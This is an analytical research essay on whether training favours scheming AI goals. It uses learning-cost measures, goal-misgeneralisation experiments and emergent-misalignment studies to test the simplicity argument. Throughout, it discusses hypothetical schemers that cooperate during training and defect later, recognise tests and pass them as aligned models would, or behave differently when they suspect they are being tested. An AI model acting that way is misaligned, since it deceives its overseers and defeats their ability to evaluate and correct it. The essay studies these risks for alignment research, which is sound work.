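The length of a program depends on the programming language we choose. In the same way, how fast a network learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure, so different choices of these can give very different measures of complexity.

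In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers and measured the prequential code length of several cues for 200,000 labels. The code length was 290 bits for whether the sequence contained the number 1, and about 398,000 bits for whether its first and last numbers were equal. Each of these rules is a single short line in Python. But Python has a command for comparing two numbers, whereas the network had to learn the comparison from examples, with 50,000 different numbers to compare. It gave such high probability to wrong labels that the code for the second rule was longer than the 200,000 bits it takes to send the labels without a network.

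The number of bits needed to encode the labels can also change when only the length of training does. Paren's transformer learned the 18-bit parity cue from 80,000 examples only when it had ten times as many training steps. Encoding another 80,000 labels would take at least about 80,000 bits with the network from the shorter run, but almost none with the network from the longer run. Yet 16 bits are enough to specify which nine of the 18 input bits matter. Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found eight of the nine relevant bits does no better than one that has found none.

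If a network never learns a rule, its loss doesn't fall, so its excess loss is zero, the same as if it had known the rule from the start. The estimate is therefore meaningful only for rules the network eventually learns.

### Starting from a network that already knows something

This dependence on the learner helps the simplicity argument. If the sender and receiver start with the same pretrained network, the code only has to describe what the network hasn't already learned. The excess loss then estimates the rule's conditional complexity given that network. Marty and colleagues similarly expect pretraining to make complex solutions accessible with less data.

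Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used prequential codes to study what the language model ELMo represents. They trained small networks to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. For comparison, they made a control task in which each word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared.

| | Accuracy: part of speech | Accuracy: random tags | Code length: part of speech | Code length: random tags |
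|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| Next layer up | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |

Measured by code length, the random tags take much more information to learn than parts of speech, even though the small network predicts them more accurately at the lowest layer. Between the two layers, the code length for parts of speech fell by almost half. The words and labels were the same, and only the information available to the small network had changed.

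Voita and Titov also used a code whose length directly includes the bits needed to store the small network's weights, and it gave the same pattern. Rules that took more data to learn also took more bits to store in the weights. In these tasks, then, complexity measured by learning roughly agrees with one version of complexity measured by parameters.

Lovering and colleagues adapted this method to test what pretrained models will learn next. They fine-tuned four language models from 2018 to 2020 (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In the training data, the grammatical sentences also had some irrelevant property, such as a singular noun just before the verb, so a model could either learn the grammatical rule or use the irrelevant property as a shortcut.

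The researchers first measured the code length of each cue separately. They then added ungrammatical sentences with the irrelevant property, which counted as evidence against the shortcut, and recorded how many the model needed to follow the grammatical rule almost perfectly. Across 20 pairs of cues, models needed less evidence when the grammatical rule's code length was shorter relative to the shortcut's. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship.

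Lovering and colleagues also tested the equal-fit case by adding no such sentences, so that the two cues always occurred together. The models still used the grammatical rule when it was easier to extract. This is close to the test the simplicity argument needs, because the networks already had relevant knowledge, both solutions fitted perfectly, and the researchers had separately measured how hard each cue was to extract. But they caution that they haven't shown that ease of extraction *causes* a model to use a cue. To show that, one would have to make a cue easier to extract and see whether the model's choice changes.

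### Teaching a skill and eliciting one

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the same approach to ask whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or brings out an ability it already has. They define

excess description length = L_preq − n × (the final model's average loss on new data).

Excess description length doesn't count memorisation, because it subtracts the loss on *new* data. If a network memorises random labels, its training loss falls to zero, so subtracting the training loss instead would attribute every label's bits to the model. The network's loss on new data stays at the level of guessing, so its excess description length is about zero.

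*Elicitation* brings out an ability the model already has and takes few bits, whereas *teaching* a new ability takes many. As the dataset grows, the number of bits absorbed per example falls steadily in elicitation but rises at first in teaching. Donoway and colleagues explain the initial rise by considering a skill with many parts, where a model can't generalise well until it has seen examples of most of them.

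They also ran the kind of intervention that the earlier study of language models lacked. When they first taught a model to multiply using different notation, a later multiplication task changed from teaching to elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

This suggests that the number of bits needed to teach a model a new behaviour can depend more on what the model already knows than on how complex the behaviour is. A 100-fold reduction would bring 5,000 bits down to 50, about the size of the pointers that Carlsmith considers. If a model already has a good concept of what its developers want, training may only need to elicit that concept to give the model an aligned goal. If its concept is poor, training has to teach the concept too, while a schemer's goal might use a concept the model already has. However, the framework covers only supervised fine-tuning,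 and experiments by Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can redirect a model with far fewer bits.

Finzi and colleagues base *epiplexity* on program length but add a time limit. Among programs that run within the limit, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the program and the data. The epiplexity is the length of that program, and it measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find.

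Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with rows of cells that change in steps, under a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The programs for the three rules they compare are almost equally long. But when they trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps, the models learned one rule easily, failed to predict another, and improved steadily on the third. Only the third rule had high epiplexity. The researchers also define a version of epiplexity that takes a pretrained model as given, but mostly leave its use to later work.

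### Predicting learning from learning

If we measure how easily a network learns each cue and then predict that it will learn the easiest one, we seem to have explained nothing. For an ideal Bayesian learner, a rule's complexity measured this way is just its prior probability expressed in bits. In the example with colour and shape, saying that colour is 57 bits simpler is another way of saying that the learner considers it about 10^17 times as likely. This looks like Carlsmith's trivial simplicity.

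The reply is that the researchers measure each cue on its own and then predict what happens when cues compete. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the prediction follows from the laws of probability. For a network trained by gradient descent, it could be wrong, because learning part of one cue might make another easier to learn or remove the pressure to learn it at all. The weaker correlation for GPT-2 shows that the predictions don't always work well. When they do, the network behaves as though each cue had a fairly stable complexity, which isn't true by definition.

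It also lets us follow Hubinger's suggestion of choosing the computer whose prior best matches machine learning, by using the network itself as the computer.

But this reply makes the simplicity argument harder to defend. Hubinger's case that schemers' goals are simpler relies on our sense of which goals have short descriptions, and the rule about first and last numbers shows that this sense is a poor guide to how quickly a network learns. A defender would have to measure how quickly a network learns each goal, and it is hard to construct data in which only a schemer's goal predicts the right answer.

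### Learning cost and the four conditions

The number of bits a pretrained network needs to learn a rule is nearly the right measure, because what the network already knows adds no bits. However, a model may first have to learn the format of the answers, which adds bits unrelated to the rule. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. When we compare two goals, extra bits of this kind should largely cancel.

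The evidence that training favours low complexity is better for this measure than for any of the others so far, because researchers have used how fast networks learn a cue to predict both when they switch cues and which of two perfectly predictive cues they use. The evidence comes from small image classifiers and older language models, and the studies didn't involve goals.

How fast a network learns a cue is, in the sense that matters most, independent of which cue training selects, because we can measure that speed before the cues compete. But the speed still depends on the same architecture and training procedure that later determine which cue wins, so we can't assume that a speed measured on one network applies to another.

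The measure is worst at estimating the size of differences in complexity. Lovering and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to detect the number 2 in four versions of their number task, and got values from 360 to 420. This 60-bit spread for a single simple cue is larger than the advantage a schemer would have under Carlsmith's 50-bit estimate.

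## Whether measurements on cues carry over to goals

Lovering and colleagues predicted which cue a pretrained network would use by first measuring each cue on its own. Doing the same for schemers would require treating a goal as a kind of cue, but goals differ from cues in several ways.

To sort images by colour, a network only has to detect the colour and give the matching label. A goal concerns outcomes, so a network with a goal also has to work out which actions lead to them. An agent whose goal is to reach a coin moves left or right depending on where the coin is, and jumps if a pit is in the way. Most of the complexity of its behaviour lies in perception and planning, which it may share with agents that have other goals.

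Networks also learn most cues from scratch, so cue experiments provide little evidence about how much complexity it takes to point to a concept the network already has. That complexity is what matters for a goal built from such concepts.

Researchers can easily tell which of two cues a model uses by showing it an image in which the cues disagree. But a schemer that recognises a test will behave as an aligned model would, so this kind of test can fail to distinguish the two models.

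Carlsmith doubts that a bias which helps with prediction would carry over to goals, since there may be no true goals to find. He compares training that favours simple goals to a person who doesn't believe in moral facts but prefers a simple morality because simple theories tend to be right about other things. This is a good objection, but it doesn't prove that the bias doesn't carry over. Untrained networks already favour functions that compress well, and a bias present before any data could affect whatever the parameters compute, including goals. But researchers chose today's architectures largely because they predict well, so what is simple for prediction may not be simple for goals.

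### The coin at the end of the level

Some experiments do use goals as the rival solutions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Hubinger's example of the agent that learned to go right comes from one of these, in the video game CoinRun. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay next to the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it but still got past the enemies and obstacles and reached the end.

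Agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. This doesn't show how strong their preference for going right was, because 2% of a long training run can still be thousands of games. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

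It is also hard to say what the agent had learned to pursue. It had an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward would follow, both of them trained. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time the actor went through and kept moving right, away from the position that the critic rated highest. The same training had given the two parts different goals, which nobody could have seen while the wall was solid.

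The experiment shows that the agent learned "go right" rather than "get the coin", but not that "go right" is simpler. Langosco and colleagues suggest simplicity as one possible cause but don't measure it. "Go right" probably has a shorter program than "get the coin", since it doesn't require recognising a coin. But Langosco and colleagues also suggest that agents may learn a goal more easily when they make progress towards it more often, and an agent can make progress to the right at almost every step.

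Another of their environments makes this alternative more plausible. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. "Collect keys" is not obviously simpler than "open chests", but an agent has to find a key before it can open a chest, so it comes across keys more often than it earns rewards.

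### Measuring the complexity of a policy

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* estimates the local learning coefficient λ, which the CoinRun experiment did not measure. This coefficient is lower when more of the nearby parameter settings work almost equally well. The paper estimates it in 25 training runs on a simplified version of another of Langosco and colleagues' tasks, in which a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese is often, but not always, in the top-left corner.

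| What the mouse does | Average λ |
|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| Heads for the corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

By this measure, seeking the corner is much simpler than seeking the cheese. For an ideal Bayesian learner, a gap of about 200 in λ would amount to roughly 4,000 bits after a million games, far more than Carlsmith's fifty bits.

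We can't transfer this number to the simplicity argument. The two policies don't perform equally well here, because the mouse that heads for the corner sometimes misses the cheese. They would if the cheese were always in the corner, but then λ would change too. λ measures how precisely the data determine the parameters, and such data wouldn't determine what the mouse should do when the cheese is elsewhere. The networks also learned everything from scratch, so 329 includes the complexity of finding the cheese and navigating to it. Late in training, λ fell gradually while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so it depends on how a network implements a policy and not only on which goal the policy serves.

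### Yellow gems and red lines

Langosco and colleagues also tested colour against shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like the familiar preference for colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this result by training over 1,000 agents. They found that shrinking the images for the network had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redesigned the task to remove this difference and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose it, while others still chose the gem.

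The likely explanation is that the network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow objects appear in both the red and green ones. An agent that has learned to find its target in the red channel can't see a green line, so it goes to the gem. In the green channel, the line and the gem are equally bright, so the agent can only tell them apart by shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the choice of channel arbitrary. In a further test, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for about half of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, so the channel seems to explain much of the behaviour but not all.

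If this is right, many of these agents never had the goal "reach yellow things", and measuring the complexity of yellow would do little to explain why they chose the gem. To measure a goal's complexity, we first have to know which goal the network has, and our description of its behaviour may be misleading.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the opposite ranking. The researchers trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then trained some of them further with a different object. In mazes with two objects, most of them unfamiliar, the agents relied more on shape than on colour. Their choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and in about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose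 more often.

They explain the choices with a model in which training raises the value of the target's features until the target as a whole is valuable enough. Features that the network learns faster receive more of the value. Suppose that shape learns three times as fast as colour and that training raises the target's value from 0 to 1. After training on a red cross, "cross" is worth 0.75 and "red" 0.25. If the next target is a black cross, its shape already provides 0.75, so only 0.25 remains to divide. "Black" receives a quarter of that, or about 0.06, whereas it would have received 0.25 if the agent had started with the black cross. (These numbers are invented, and the model in the paper also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another.)

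This matters because Hubinger makes the simplicity argument for the scenario in which the path of training hardly matters. In these experiments, goals from the first stage persisted through the second and inhibited new ones. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version of the model that ignored it did almost as well. But the model's learning speeds aren't an independent measure of complexity, because Brown and Young inferred them from the agents' choices. The best support for these speeds is that those fitted to agents trained in one stage also predicted the choices of agents trained in two.

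### Narrow and general misalignment

Experiments on language models come closer to measuring the complexity of a disposition given a world model. Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow area often makes it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) examines why the model doesn't learn only the narrow behaviour.

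Researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Adding good advice on other topics to the data didn't separate the two behaviours. With enough good advice to eliminate the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The researchers succeeded by penalizing any change to the model's answers outside medicine. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. This gave the researchers two solutions to the same medical task, one narrow and one general. They produced such a pair in three ways, one using a single steering vector and two using small sets of extra weights, and then compared the solutions.

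| Test | Result | Closest notion of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the added weights and measure the training loss | The general solution reaches a lower loss with smaller weights | Size of the weights, given the original model |
| Add random noise to the added weights | The narrow solution gets worse faster | Bits needed to specify the weights, given the original model |
| Remove the penalty and keep training | The narrow solution turns into the general one | None, it is the preference we want to explain |

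The first two tests measure only what fine-tuning adds to a model that already understands medicine and misconduct, so they come close to measuring what the simplicity argument requires. Neither test depends on which solution ordinary training picks, yet both favour that solution.

But solutions with small weights don't necessarily have short descriptions. Soligo and colleagues note that the general solution changes the model's answers about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions. A small change to the weights may be enough to do this because it acts on something with large effects throughout the network. This would resemble amplification in the cue experiments, where a feature becomes easier to use without becoming simpler.

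The general solution also has a lower training loss than the narrow one, even when each is at its best scale, so training favors it for a reason other than simplicity. A commenter on the post suggests that this is because a narrowly misaligned model has to identify which questions are medical. If it gives only 95% probability to a question being medical, it has to put some probability on good advice, which raises its loss whenever the training answer is bad. If this lowers the probability of each training answer by 5%, and we treat each answer as a single label, the extra loss is about 0.07 bits per answer, or about 440 bits over 6,000 examples. That is much more than the fifty bits that might separate two pointers.

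Another commenter doubts that the model would often be unsure, since language models are good at recognising medical questions. A third gives a more mundane explanation: the narrow solution comes from training with an extra penalty, and there is no reason to expect that penalty to improve the fit to the medical data. This seems right, so we can't tell how well the best possible narrow solution would fit. The third test shows that training can move the model from the narrow solution to the general one, but a difference in fit could explain that just as well as a difference in complexity could.

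Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for alternative solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that had a similar or lower training loss and were better aligned in general. They also found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly uses what the model already has.

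*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls this explanation contested, however, and cites evidence that measured emergent misalignment changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge. Soligo and colleagues also found that they could produce a narrow solution by training repeatedly on about four examples for the smaller set of extra weights and 15 to 25 for the larger one. Although these models gave bad medical advice much less often, the result shows that training does not produce the general solution for every amount of data.

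A generally misaligned model is not a schemer, because it misbehaves openly and in training. Comparing narrow with general misalignment can still support opposite conclusions about schemers. If narrow misalignment is hard to learn because the model must behave differently in different situations, scheming should be hard to learn too, since a schemer cooperates in training and stops later. But if general misalignment is easy to learn because the model applies a single disposition everywhere, a schemer's goal could be easy to learn too, since it also stays the same. We can't tell from the experiment which description fits a schemer. One commenter says that it is much easier to change a model's personality than to teach it an arbitrary condition, such as answering well only when it sees a password, but adds that some personalities are themselves conditional. Another suggests that the same effect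 makes it easy to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, in which case an aligned disposition may also be easy to learn.

### Why no training data isolate a schemer's goal

In these experiments, researchers could see which solution a model had learned, but motivations are harder to tell apart. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that very different motivations can produce behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards highly. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists three: wanting reward or influence for its own sake, wanting influence as a means to some long-term goal (as schemers do), and pursuing a mix of proxies that happens to suit the training tasks. The best versions of all three lead to the same behaviour, so something other than behaviour must determine which one a model learns.

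A comment on *Physics of RL* proposes that some motivations help a model improve at its tasks faster. For example, a model that reasons explicitly about reward may find good strategies sooner, and training could reinforce that reasoning before other motivations catch up. Prequential code length measures a different kind of learning speed, which reflects how much information it takes to give the model a motivation in the first place.

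To measure how many bits it takes to learn a cue, researchers use data in which only that cue predicts the label. But in training, a schemer that wants paperclips gives the same answers as one that wants stamps, and the same answers as an aligned model. The measured number of bits, called the prequential code length, depends only on the inputs, the answers and the network that learns from them. It is therefore the same for all three models, and we can't attribute it to any one of their goals.

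*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for cases in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere, and proves that training in such an environment can result in goal misgeneralisation. For cues, we can remove the ambiguity by adding images in which colour and shape indicate different labels. For schemers, we would have to add situations in which a schemer would stop cooperating, and treat the uncooperative action as correct. But if we reward a model for making paperclips when it could get away with it, making paperclips becomes part of the training objective. The model no longer has to hide the goal, and a model that does what training rewards would fit the data just as well, so we would be measuring the complexity of an openly pursued goal rather than a schemer's hidden one.

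Researchers could also train a model on written reasoning in which it plans to cooperate for the sake of paperclips. Reasoning about stamps would be different text, so each goal would have its own code length. But a model can learn to write such reasoning without having the goal, much as it can write a villain's lines, and a real schemer might never write its goal down.

### An experiment with two open goals

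We can still test whether how hard a goal is to learn predicts which of two *ordinary* goals a model adopts. For example, an agent that plans journeys could aim for either the lowest price or the greatest comfort. Comfort takes longer to define than price, but a pretrained language model already has both concepts.

1. Choose one pretrained checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) and a set of journeys that require several bookings, so that the agent has to plan ahead.
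2. Train a copy on journeys where the cheapest plan is not the most comfortable, always with the cheapest plan as the correct answer. Record how many bits this takes. Then do the same for comfort with a fresh copy.
3. Train hundreds of fresh copies, with different random seeds, on journeys where the same plan is both the cheapest and the most comfortable.
4. Give these copies new journeys where price and comfort conflict, and record which goal each copy pursues.

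Donoway and colleagues' excess description length would suit the second step. It depends on the starting parameters, the training algorithm and the order of the examples, so we would keep the first two fixed and average over several orders. It can also be negative if training continues until the model gets worse on new data, so we would have to stop training before that happens.

We would learn little from a single pair of goals, because any measure has an even chance of predicting the right one. With dozens of pairs, we could check whether the number of bits each goal takes to learn predicts the agents' choices better than the length of its definition or the size of the weight changes. We could also estimate how strongly training favours goals that take fewer bits to learn. Suppose that price takes 40 bits less to learn than comfort and 80% of the copies choose it. Those are odds of four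 to one, which a strict simplicity prior would give for a difference of two bits, so each measured bit would have only a twentieth of the effect that the prior assigns it. At that rate, a schemer's fifty-bit advantage would make it about six times as likely as an aligned model, instead of a quadrillion times.

The maze experiments suggest some precautions. A copy might adopt a third goal that we hadn't considered, like the agents that looked for a colour channel. We could look for this by checking whether its choices on some journeys predict its choices on others. The checkpoint might also prefer cheap journeys from the start, so we would have to test it before any training. To find out whether copies adopt a goal because it is easier to learn, we could make comfort easier to learn and see whether more copies adopt it. We should do this by teaching the model facts about comfortable travel,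 without rewarding it for comfortable bookings, because Brown and Young found that goals from earlier training persist.

Even a clear result would leave out much of what makes schemers different. In the simplicity argument, training can select from a huge number of schemers' goals, while this experiment includes only two goals. We could add more, but a model could still achieve each of them within one task, whereas a schemer's goal has to extend far beyond it.

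The experiment also doesn't require a model to work out that it should pursue one goal now to achieve another later. If a copy learned to book cheap journeys whenever it suspected a test, and comfortable ones otherwise, the fourth step would classify it as having the goal of low prices.
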